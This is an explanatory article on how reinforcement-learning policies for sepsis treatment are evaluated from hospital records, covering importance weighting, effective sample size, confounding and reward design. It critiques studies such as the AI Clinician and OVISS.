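In the following example, the policy divides its probability among several doses, so some weights are below 1.

| Patient | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +100 (survived) |
| 2 | 1 | −100 (died) |
| 3 | 1 | +100 (survived) |
| 4 | 0.5 | −100 (died) |
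| 5 | 0.5 | +100 (survived) |

The clinicians' result is the plain mean, +20. The weighted estimate for the policy is 4,000 / 43, or about +93, but the effective sample size behind this apparently large improvement is only 43² / 1,602.5, or about 1.15. Patient 1 has nearly all the weight, and if she had died, the estimate would have been about −93. The ordinary estimate is +800, which is above the scale's maximum of +100.

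When stays are long, a few patients usually carry most of the weight. If clinicians give the recommended dose 30% of the time, the probability that they give it at all 18 steps of a stay is 0.3¹⁸, or about 4 in 10 billion. Even with 80% agreement per step, fewer than 2% of such patients would receive the recommended dose at every step. When a policy recommends a single dose in each state, its estimated value therefore depends on very few patients, most of whom had short stays.

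### What the weights assume

The method needs **overlap**, which means that in every state, clinicians must sometimes have given each dose that the policy would give. If no doctor ever withheld vasopressors from patients in deep shock, weighting the records cannot show what would have happened to those patients without the drugs.

It also assumes **no unmeasured confounding**. For example, 200 patients might have the same recorded state, though half look well at the bedside and half look ill. To keep the example simple, a vasopressor makes no difference, so 90% of the patients who look well and 50% of those who look ill survive with or without it. Doctors withhold it from 90 of the patients who look well and 10 of those who look ill. Among these 100 untreated patients, 81 + 5 = 86 survive. The records don't show how patients looked, so all 100 get the same weight, and a policy of never giving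 the drug appears to achieve 86% survival. Its true survival rate is 70%, the same as for any other policy in this example. This bias arises even though the effective sample size is 100, so a large effective sample size does not protect against it.

Finally, the weights require **an accurate estimate of the clinician policy**, meaning the probabilities with which doctors chose their doses. Researchers estimate these with another model, and small errors multiply. If that model makes each of 18 probabilities 20% too low, the patient's weight comes out about 55 times too large.

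The coarse dose categories are also a problem because the calculation treats all patients in a category as having received the same treatment. In the top fluid category, the outcomes of patients who received two litres can count as evidence for giving 600 mL.

### Predicting the result with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. It trains a network to satisfy

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [ *r* + γ × Σ π(*a′* | *s′*) Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

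where the sum runs over the doses *a′* available in the next state. Q-learning, which most of the policies in the previous section use, takes the highest Q value in the next state. Fitted Q-evaluation takes the average over the doses that the policy would actually give, so it measures a fixed policy and does not search for a better one. The average Q value of the policy's doses in the patients' first states is then its estimated value.

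The method needs no clinician policy and uses every patient, so its intervals tend to be narrow, which can be misleading. Where doctors rarely gave a dose, the network extrapolates from other doses or other patients, and an interval based on resampling patients does not include the error this causes. Confounding also remains. In the example with 200 patients, the network would learn that 86% survive without the drug.

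Doubly robust estimation uses the model's prediction and then corrects it with the recorded outcomes. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

V(*t*) = V̂(*s*) + ρ × [ *r* + γ × V(*t* + 1) − Q̂(*s*, *a*) ]

where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and ρ is the ratio π/*b* for that one step. The bracket is the model's error for the dose the patient received. If the model is accurate, the errors average out to zero. If the clinician policy is accurate, the weighted errors cancel the model's bias. Only one of the two has to be right, hence the name, but the method still needs overlap and has no defence against unmeasured confounding.

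It also still depends on a few patients. Suppose the five patients above received one dose each, and a model predicts a return of 80 for patient 1 and 20 for each of the others, whichever dose they get. The average prediction is 32, and adding the weighted average of the errors, about 17, gives a doubly robust estimate of 49. If patient 1 had died, the estimate would have been −137, which is lower than the average return if every patient had died.

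### The AI Clinician's value and the "98 per cent"

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the median values of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for clinicians in the eRI. They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which draws patients at random from the test data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recalculated the estimate for each of many such samples. In their abstract, they describe the value of the AI Clinician's treatment as "on average reliably higher" than that of clinicians.

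Bootstrapping shows how much an estimate depends on which recorded patients are in the sample, but it cannot add outcomes that never occurred among the heavily weighted patients. In the five-patient example, patient 1 survived, so she survives in every resample that includes her. About two-thirds of the resamples do, and all of these give an estimate of at least +82. A bootstrap interval can be narrow just because none of the few heavily weighted patients died.

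The bias from choosing the best of 500 models on MIMIC-III could be large. If all 500 were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about three standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the chosen model would appear about 15 points better than it is. Ranking the models by their lower confidence bounds does not remove the bias, because a bound can also be too high by luck. The eRI result does not have this bias.

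It has another problem, which becomes clear when the values are turned into death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give an approximate conversion, which for rewards of ±100 is

V ≈ 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2*m*)

where *m* is mortality and T the average number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, as in MIMIC-III, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to 1.4%. Stays may have been shorter in the eRI, but even with no discounting at all, 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 8%, half the observed rate. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could achieve this, particularly as pooled trials of liberal and sparing fluid found no difference in deaths. A more likely explanation is that the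 patients with large weights were healthier than the rest.

Wighton gave a different figure in the Imperial College London press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, writing that the system's advice "matched or was better than the human doctors' decision" 98 per cent of the time. The release does not define the figure, but "better" can only mean a higher estimated value, because no patient had received the system's advice and the records show only what followed the dose the doctor gave.

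A figure close to 100% would be unremarkable on that measure, because the AI Clinician picks the dose with the highest value in its own table. By that table, its dose will match or beat the doctor's almost every time, whether or not the table is right. "Matched" also covers the many steps at which the policy recommended no vasopressor and the doctor gave none. The study could not have shown that doctors were wrong, or no better than the machine, in nearly every case, though a reader could easily take the 98% to mean that.

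### Reading mortality off a curve

A value of 84.5 means little to a doctor, so some researchers have converted their estimates into mortality rates. Raghu and colleagues did this for their 2017 policies with continuous states. They estimated the return of each recorded dose under the physicians' policy, using a simpler model with 1,250 groups of states. They then sorted these returns into bins and calculated the mortality rate in each bin, using a test set of 3,580 patients, to produce a curve of mortality against return. Mortality was lower where the predicted return was higher. Finally, they estimated the value of each learned policy with the doubly robust method and read the corresponding mortality off the curve.

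| Policy | Estimated return (maximum 15) | Mortality from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9.87 | 13.9% ± 0.5 |
| Network using the raw measurements | 10.16 | 12.8% ± 0.5 |
| Network using compressed measurements | 10.73 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |

The better policy's estimate is 2.7 percentage points below the physicians'. The paper gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6 points for the reduction, calculated from opposite ends of the two error bars (13.4 − 11.6 and 14.4 − 10.8). The abstract uses the favourable end of this range, a reduction of "up to 3.6%".

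The curve gave a mortality of 13.9% for physicians, close to the 13.7% observed in the test set. This is a useful check, but only for the treatment the patients received. Patients with low predicted returns are mostly very sick, so the curve largely describes how mortality varies with severity of illness. Using it to estimate a new policy's mortality requires assuming that raising a patient's predicted return by changing the dose lowers the risk of death as much as being less ill would.

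The conversion also adds no evidence that the policy is better. That evidence comes entirely from the difference between returns of 9.87 and 10.73, which depends on the doubly robust estimate and its assumptions. The paper is inconsistent about which patients it used for this estimate, referring to the training set in the methods section and the test set in the results section. A policy usually looks better on the patients it learned from.

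### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues examined how well these estimates work for sepsis treatment. They had noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many of them die, so an algorithm with no data on untreated ones can rate a rarely used option, such as minimal treatment, as better. A useful evaluation method should flag such a policy.

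Gottesman and colleagues took 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III and used 750 groups of states and the usual 25 actions. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and estimating its value on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 patients in each test set had a weight above zero, because only their doctors had given the recommended dose at every step. They call this count the effective sample size. The formula given earlier would give at most 25, and less if the weights were unequal.

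Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. The researchers then tried the most favourable case they could construct, a policy that always gives the dose doctors most often gave in that state. It matched the treatment of 167 patients throughout their stays, which averaged six steps. Even a policy that imitates clinicians as closely as a fixed rule can is therefore evaluated on only 4% of the patients.

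The different estimators gave conflicting answers:

- The unweighted estimates missed the possible range of ±100 by many orders of magnitude.
- A prediction from the learned model alone put the policy's value at about 70. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, the survival of every patient would be worth only about 50, so the model was promising no deaths and shorter stays as well.
- The weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the physicians, although the values of all the policies varied a great deal between splits. This estimate uses the same kind of optimistic model.
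- Weighted importance sampling without a model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy. The policy that came out best was one of never giving any fluid or vasopressor.

The last result occurs because the only patients with any weight under a no-treatment policy are those whom doctors never treated, and they were at low risk to begin with. Weighting could correct for this if enough patients as sick as the treated ones had also gone untreated, but hardly any had. A learned policy that recommends little treatment could look good for the same reason.

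The policies were also unstable. When the researchers reran the clustering with 100 clusters from a different random starting point, the new policy recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Researchers who build hundreds of models and keep the best are therefore choosing among policies that may recommend quite different treatments, using scores that depend on a few dozen patients.

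Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights. They also suggest policies that assign probabilities to several doses, because more patients then have a nonzero weight. The doctor would choose among these doses, which may be desirable anyway. They argue against dismissing the records, comparing this to telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues. But they think the records can at most show which of the decisions doctors already make work best, and cannot reveal a better treatment that nobody has tried.

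### The 2019 guidelines

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) presents a shorter version of this argument. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019, less than three months after the same journal published the AI Clinician paper. It gives readers three questions to ask about any such study. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the policy behave as intended with future patients?

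The third question is about errors that even a perfect estimate of a policy's value would miss. An algorithm rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may learn to give harmful amounts of vasopressor. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if the standard of care has changed.

On the second question, Gottesman and colleagues cite an effective sample size of "a few dozen" from their earlier work. They conclude that learning from records will be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Three of them, Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, had also worked on the AI Clinician, so the warning came partly from its own developers. However, the guidelines do not give an effective sample size for the AI Clinician, which a reader following their advice would want.

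The two papers are in some tension. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors nearly twice as often as doctors gave them, which is more than a refinement of practice. The further a policy departs from practice, the fewer patients there are to test it on. In the policy's favor, it mostly recommended small doses, and its estimated advantage held up at other hospitals. But testing on other hospitals does not remove the bias if doctors there also give more treatment to patients who look sicker.

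Later methods such as conservative Q-learning partly follow the guidelines' advice. If a policy stays close to the recorded doses, more patients have some weight in the estimate of its value. But the policy also has less room to improve on what doctors already do, so a study may need a large effective sample to detect the smaller benefit.

### Checking the weights in 2026

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, routinely test whether their weights have done their job. In a randomised trial, patients on a high dose and patients on a low dose are about equally old and equally ill at the start. Correct weights should produce the same balance in hospital records. For a recorded variable *x*, such as lactate, and any sequence of doses, this average should equal the average of *x* over all patients:

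(1/*n*) × Σ [ *x* / Π *b*(*a* | *s*) ], summed over the patients who received that sequence

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis task, with up to 18 four-hour steps and 25 actions. They built their own models of the clinicians' doses because the earlier continuous-state studies they followed had not published any. The weights depend on an accurate model of the clinicians' policy, but their best model fell well short, with a macro F1 score of 0.48 on the test patients. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common doses equal importance.

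On the test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for the first two steps but less alike after that. When the researchers considered only fluid, with five possible doses, the improvement lasted four steps. Shortening the stays sometimes helped too.

The number of possible dose sequences explains much of this. There are 25 after one step, 625 after two and 15,625 after three, close to the number of patients in the whole dataset. When the researchers cut the training set to the size of the test set, balance lasted no longer than it did in the test set, so small samples are at least part of the problem.

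Spear and colleagues show that two common remedies for extreme weights make the balance look acceptable even late in the stay, but only as an artefact. One remedy caps the weights. After enough steps, nearly every patient's weight reaches the cap, so the weights are nearly all the same and the calculation becomes an unweighted comparison. The other divides the weights by their total, as weighted importance sampling does, and has a similar effect once only one or two patients remain in each sequence.

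The paper concludes that the sepsis studies are either biased or too complex for this check to assess. The second possibility deserves some weight, since comparing every exact sequence of doses is harder than evaluating one policy. Even a better result would not have settled whether the studies are biased, because groups with similar lactate and age could still have differed in how ill they looked to the doctor.

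### A language-model policy built for evaluation

Large language models pose an extra problem because free text does not come with a probability for each dose. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model on clinicians' decisions. The model reads a patient's measurements as text and replies with digits for one of five vasopressor levels and one of five fluid levels. They restricted the reply to these digits so that they could calculate the exact probability of each of the 25 combinations.

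The system draws eight suggestions from the language model. A separate network, trained on patient outcomes, scores them, discards those on which its two internal estimates disagree too much, and picks the remaining one with the highest value. The probability of choosing each dose has an exact formula, so the researchers know π(*a* | *s*) for the finished policy. Another language model writes an explanation only after the dose is fixed, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the choice.

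They tested it on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, with rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death.

| Policy | Doubly robust value | Fitted Q value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (estimated policy) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Network imitating clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The system's doubly robust value exceeds the clinicians' by 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Although the interval excludes zero, the result is not clear, because the effective sample size is 1.9 out of 500 and a single patient carries about two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit one of these limits. Removing the limits barely changed the system's estimated value, to 0.877, but that estimate still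 depends on very few patients.

The network in the second row of the table imitates clinicians. It has the same design as the network the researchers used to estimate the clinician policy and learned from the same decisions, but it started from different random settings. The two should have nearly the same value, yet the doubly robust estimates are −0.481 and 0.667, because small differences between the networks multiply over a stay. The interval for the imitating network runs from −0.819 to 0.896, so the method can hardly distinguish an excellent policy from a disastrous one.

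Fitted Q-evaluation gives more sensible values for that network and also favours the new system, by 0.118. But its value for the clinicians' policy, whose results are the easiest to check, is 0.100 lower than the doubly robust estimate. Because the methods disagree this much about known results, a gain of 0.118 is unconvincing. Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone. But the doubly robust estimate uses the fitted Q predictions, as they acknowledge, so it is not an independent confirmation.

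The estimated benefit is also implausibly large. Stays averaged between nine and ten decisions, so with γ = 0.99 the value would be about 0.92 if every patient survived. By the same conversion as before, the estimated value of 0.881 corresponds to a mortality of about 2%, compared with the 15.2% observed. The researchers warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

They then tested the language model on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, 34% of whom had died. They evaluated only the vasopressor level, and they mixed each policy with the local clinicians' policy until no ratio could exceed 20. They also required the effective sample size to be at least 10% of the patients in a validation set at every step. The advantage over clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The weights were better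 controlled in this test, but the hospitals and the task differ too much to attribute the whole change to better overlap.

Pei and colleagues report these weaknesses openly. They write that exact probabilities make off-policy evaluation applicable but not precise. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, so their own result is not an isolated case. Eight years after the first warnings, the estimated value of a policy designed specifically for evaluation still depends on about two patients.

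### What other new methods offer as proof

Some recent papers omit the effective sample size and rely on measures that cannot show an advantage over doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) presents a method that lowers the reward for a dose more the further the patient's state and the dose are from similar cases in the data. It compares the resulting policy with that of an existing method on two main measures. In the last steps of a stay, the new policy agreed with clinicians 86.4% of the time and the existing method's policy 75.0%. The new policy's doses also had a slightly higher average Q value than the clinicians' doses (+0.0138), while the existing method's doses had a lower one (−0.0169).

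The Q values come from the same network that the policy learned from. If the network overestimates the value of a dose, the policy is more likely to choose that dose, and the same error then raises the policy's estimated value. Raghu and colleagues had warned in 2017 that comparing returns directly in this way is likely to give invalid results.

Agreement with clinicians late in the stay is no better as a test. If the patient survived, Wanjari takes it as a sign that the policy has learned how to get patients to discharge, and if the patient died, as a sign that the policy has detected a crisis. Since both outcomes count in the policy's favour, late agreement can't show whether the treatment worked. Over the whole stay, the new policy agreed with clinicians less often than the existing method did (64.2% compared with 68.7%).

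*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with two models that predict which treatment is appropriate. The choices are no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both. If either prediction model is confident enough about fluid or a vasopressor, its choice overrides the learned policy. The main result in the abstract is "high treatment accuracy". The only treatment choices in the records to check against are the doctors' own, so accuracy here has to mean agreement with them. A perfectly accurate system would give every patient the treatment they had already received, which would leave the number of deaths unchanged.

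## Comparing patients whose treatment matched the policy with those whose did not

Doctors' doses vary, so some patients in the records happened to receive roughly what a learned policy would have recommended. A concordance analysis compares the mortality rate among these patients with the rate among the rest, so its result doesn't have to be converted into mortality. But doctors' doses match a policy more often in some kinds of patient than in others, and this alone can produce a large difference in mortality.

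### The AI Clinician's mortality curve

For each patient in the eRI, Komorowski and colleagues subtracted the recommended dose from the dose given at every step and averaged the differences. They plotted mortality against this average. Mortality was lowest where the average difference was zero, and it rose as patients received more or less of either treatment than the policy recommended. In announcing the result, Imperial's biomedical research centre wrote that when the doctor's decision differed from the system's, "a patient had a reduced chance of survival" (Imperial BRC, 2018). This accurately describes the records, but many readers will take it to mean that the difference in dose caused the deaths.

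A patient's average difference can be zero even when the doses did not match, because receiving 500 mL more than recommended in one step cancels out receiving 500 mL less in the next. Fluid doses were close to the recommendation (within 10 mL per hour or 10%) only about 36% of the time, so some patients may be at the bottom of the curve because their differences cancelled out.

We would also expect a curve of this shape if the policy were useless. When a mildly ill patient receives no vasopressor and the policy recommends none, the difference is zero. A difference of 0.5 µg/kg/min in either direction requires a given or recommended dose at least that high, and such doses mostly occur in severe shock. Patients with large differences are therefore likely to be sicker than those near zero.

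### A policy with no effect

In a hypothetical example, mildly ill patients have a 10% risk of death and severely ill patients a 50% risk, whatever dose they receive, so following the policy does not affect survival. Doctors' doses match the policy in 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

| Illness | Matched patients | Deaths | Unmatched patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
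| Severe | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 18 (18%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

Mortality is 24 percentage points lower among the matched patients only because most of them were mildly ill. This is confounding by indication, because severity affects both whether the dose matches the policy and whether the patient dies.

### Random doses and no treatment

Gottesman and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses for a policy learned from MIMIC-III and found the usual U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses agreed. A policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anyone produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

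For a policy that never treats anyone, the difference between the given and recommended doses is the dose given. Its curve shows only that patients on higher doses die more often, which they do because they are sicker. Other policies' curves look similar because of how doses are grouped into categories. Each recommended dose is the median of its category, and most recorded doses are small while a few are very large. On a scale wide enough for the largest doses, every category's median except the top one's is close to zero. So unless a policy recommends the top category, the difference is almost the same as the dose given.

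The AI Clinician used the same kind of categories. Its fluid curve extends to 1,200 mL in each direction, but two of its four categories for patients who receive fluid end at 180 mL or less. Gottesman and colleagues showed that a curve of this kind cannot distinguish good advice from bad, but they did not test the AI Clinician itself, so their result is not evidence that its advice is bad. They suggested that categories of equal width might reduce the problem, but very few patients would then fall into the higher ones. In general, they recommended avoiding the method and asking clinicians whether the advice makes sense.

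The test appeared in May 2018, and three of its authors also worked on the AI Clinician paper, published five months later. That paper compares the estimated value of its policy with those of random and no-treatment policies, but its main figures show the mortality curve only for the AI Clinician. With curves for the other two policies, readers could have judged how much of the U shape to discount.

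### One decision about vasopressin

A stronger kind of concordance analysis adjusts for how ill the patients were. The most prominent example is the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. Their policy, which they call a rule, decides only whether to start vasopressin this hour in a patient with septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. It does not set a dose or advise when to stop.

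The researchers developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and kept another 628 from the same hospitals for internal validation. They tested it on 10,217 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). They divided each stay into hourly steps with 14 variables, carrying the last value forward when a measurement was missing. Each patient's data ended after 120 hours, at death, on leaving intensive care, or after 12 hours off norepinephrine.

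Some of these patients may not have had septic shock. The diagnosis requires a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, but the median at the onset of shock was 1.9 in the patients used for development and 1.8 in MIMIC-IV and eICU. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), whose guide *ABC'S of AI* uses OVISS as its worked example, doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in those two databases. Fewer than a tenth of the MIMIC-IV patients have any record of mechanical ventilation, compared with 55% of the AI Clinician's sepsis patients at the same hospital. The ventilation data are probably incomplete, which matters because ventilation is one of the variables that indicate how ill a patient is.

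### What the rule was rewarded for

In its appraisal *OVISS* (2025), The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care studies, lists the points that the rule was trained to maximise.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean pressure rises from below 65 to at least 65 mm Hg over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
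| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

If only survival and death are counted, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points, one for each hour. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours earns the same, because the penalty for death takes 20 points from 44. Murray and colleagues also warn that small rewards repeated over many hours can outweigh the penalty for death.

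Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 subtracts only 6 points from the total calculated at the start of the stay, while the hours survived before it add about 70. In the article's first online version, Kalimouttou and colleagues called the 0.99 epsilon and described it as a balance between exploration and exploitation. That description does not fit offline learning, which does not try out any actions. *JAMA* issued a correction in May 2025, and the corrected article calls the number gamma, the discount factor. The main results are the same in both versions.

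The points also favour vasopressin for reasons that have little to do with survival. The drug raises blood pressure, so nurses can reduce the norepinephrine. Suppose that the mean pressure rises from 62 to 66 mm Hg and the norepinephrine dose falls from 0.12 to 0.09 µg/kg/min. Each change earns one point. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so it also falls by one, which earns three more points. Replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can therefore earn five points, a quarter of the penalty for death, even if the patient's chance of survival has not changed.

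### What the rule recommended

In the external datasets, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would have started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. The patients' median SOFA score at that point would have been 7 instead of 9, and their median lactate 2.5 instead of 3.6.

| Dataset | Patients | Started by doctors | Recommended by the rule | Norepinephrine at start (doctors / rule) | Hours since onset (doctors / rule) |
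|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 / 0.16 | 4 / 5 |
| eICU | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 / 0.35 | 6 / 3 |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 6 / 4 |

These medians describe different patients, since the rule's figures include thousands of people who never received vasopressin. The rule differed from clinicians mainly in recommending the drug for many more patients, most of them less ill. Its median start time was only an hour earlier than clinicians' overall, and in MIMIC-IV it was an hour later.

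The Bottom Line raises the concern that the training method, fitted Q-iteration, did not penalize choosing an action that doctors never took in a given condition. A rule that gives vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as doctors did will often recommend it in conditions where doctors rarely started it.

Kalimouttou and colleagues first evaluated the rule with weighted importance sampling, which put it 31 points ahead of the clinicians (95% interval 15 to 52). The advantage was 33 points in MIMIC-IV, 22 in eICU and 43 at UPMC. In the internal validation set it was 15 (interval −48 to 129). The main article does not report an effective sample size, and according to The Bottom Line, the researchers did not report how accurately they had modelled the doctors' decisions. The 31-point difference cannot be converted into deaths avoided, because the score combines survival with changes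 in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine.

The concordance analysis produced the result that received the most attention, an adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) when the doctor's action matched the rule compared with when it did not. If 42% of patients with unmatched care died, this ratio would correspond to deaths in about 37% of those with matched care.

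### How weighting adjusts for severity

The researchers adjusted for severity with inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by one divided by the probability, given the recorded data, that the patient would receive the treatment they did. In the example with no effect, matched patients with mild illness each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and those with severe illness get 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted matched group then represents 100 mild and 100 severe cases, with 8 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 60 deaths, or 30%. The same calculation gives 30% for the unmatched group, so the false benefit disappears.

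Weighting is particularly useful when treatment decisions recur every hour. Suppose vasopressin improves survival by lowering lactate. Adjusting for later lactate levels in an ordinary regression would hide part of the benefit, but leaving lactate out would fail to account for a reason for starting the drug. Weighting avoids both problems by estimating each hour's probability of treatment only from what had happened up to then.

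If doctors rarely follow the rule for patients in a certain condition, the few patients who were treated that way get very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights to stop a few patients from dominating the result. The Bottom Line asks how many weights reached the cap, because capping brings back some of the confounding that the weights are meant to remove.

### Severity that the records miss

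Weighting can balance the two groups only on what the records contain. Suppose that in the same example the records have the correct severity for 80% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, while doctors at the bedside see how ill each patient really is. Weighting by recorded severity then gives a mortality of 21% for matched patients and 39% for unmatched ones. The adjustment reduces the gap only from 24 percentage points to 18, even though the policy still has no effect.

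The OVISS data do not include the source of infection or when doctors removed or drained it. Murray and colleagues note that antibiotics and culture results are also missing. The Bottom Line mentions heart ultrasound and how quickly colour returns to the skin after it is pressed, both of which can influence the decision to start a drug.

This missing information could bias the comparison for or against the rule. At least 56% of the external patients never received vasopressin although the rule recommended it. Many of them were probably recovering on norepinephrine alone, and their survival counts against the rule. But doctors may withhold a second drug from a dying patient whose family has agreed to limit treatment, and that patient's death counts in the rule's favour. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients, but the exclusions listed for OVISS do not mention them.

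The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis only in patients who had received vasopressin and for whom the rule had recommended it. The results were similar, so limits on treatment are unlikely to explain the whole association. However, this comparison is weakened by the fact that patients whose doctors started the drug late were often sicker by the time they received it.

### Immortal time and the meaning of "similar to the rule"

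Comparisons of early and late treatment can also suffer from immortal time bias. Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin at hour 10, and researchers compare patients who received it then with everyone else. Patients can join the first group only by surviving until hour 10. Anyone who dies at hour 3 is counted in the other group, although the death was not caused by failing to follow the rule.

OVISS largely avoids this problem by judging each hour separately. A patient without vasopressin at hour 3 counts as matching the rule if the rule has not yet recommended it. Some bias could return if a patient starts vasopressin three hours late and the hours after that count as matching again, because only patients who survived the delay can contribute those hours. The main article does not specify how it classifies them. Another solution is a target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the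 trial they would have liked to run and start follow-up for both strategies at the same moment. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* (White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues, 2025) used this design to compare vasopressin within six hours with usual care. The design addresses bias from immortal time but not from unrecorded severity.

Judging each hour separately makes the result harder to interpret. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors also gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour, so many of the matching hours must be ones in which the rule had not yet recommended vasopressin and the doctor had not yet given it.

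The odds ratio of 0.81 compares hours of usual care that matched the rule with hours that did not, so it does not compare the rule with usual care. It is easy to misread, and the article itself describes the comparison as "similar vs different" in one place and as a comparison with clinicians' actions in another. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reported that earlier initiation had reduced the odds of death by 19% compared with usual care, which the analysis did not test.

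### How easily the result could change

To estimate how much unrecorded severity it would take to explain the association, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (or its inverse, if the ratio is below 1), the formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here √0.81 = 0.9, whose inverse is 1.11, so E = 1.46. A factor that made both matching the rule and surviving 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole association. For the upper end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically non-significant.

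These numbers are modest for septic shock. In a separate vasopressin study by Sacha and colleagues, patients who started vasopressin while receiving 28 µg/min of norepinephrine had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started it while receiving 9 µg/min. OVISS adjusts for the norepinephrine dose, but an unrecorded factor such as an undrained abscess could plausibly affect the odds of death as much.

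The researchers also ran two tests that should show no association if the method works. In one, they checked whether matching the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one. It did not, but this is little reassurance. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours, so the test would miss even large confounding by severity.

In the other, more useful test, the researchers replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Following that rule showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). They also tried three simple rules, such as starting when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and following these was associated with more deaths. The OVISS analysis therefore does not favour every rule, which is a strength of the study because the kind of curve used for the AI Clinician can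 make even random doses look good.

However, the simple rules were weak comparators. Murray and colleagues point out that these rules start vasopressin later than current guidance suggests, and would have preferred thresholds such as a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or a lactate of 2. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether the learned rule improves on simply telling clinicians to start earlier.

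Several reasonable changes to the analysis weakened the association:

- With γ = 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).
- With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the result was no longer statistically significant.
- At UPMC, after adjustment for characteristics of the hospital and the unit, it was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).
- Among patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, there was no clear association. More than half of all starts fell within that time.

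Murray and colleagues say that all the discount factors the researchers tried, from 0.90 to 0.99, strongly favour long-term outcomes, and they suggest testing 0.5 to 0.7. But with hourly steps, a factor of 0.90 already reduces the weight of a death 24 hours away to 8%. Factors of 0.5 to 0.7 would train the rule almost entirely on outcomes in the next few hours.

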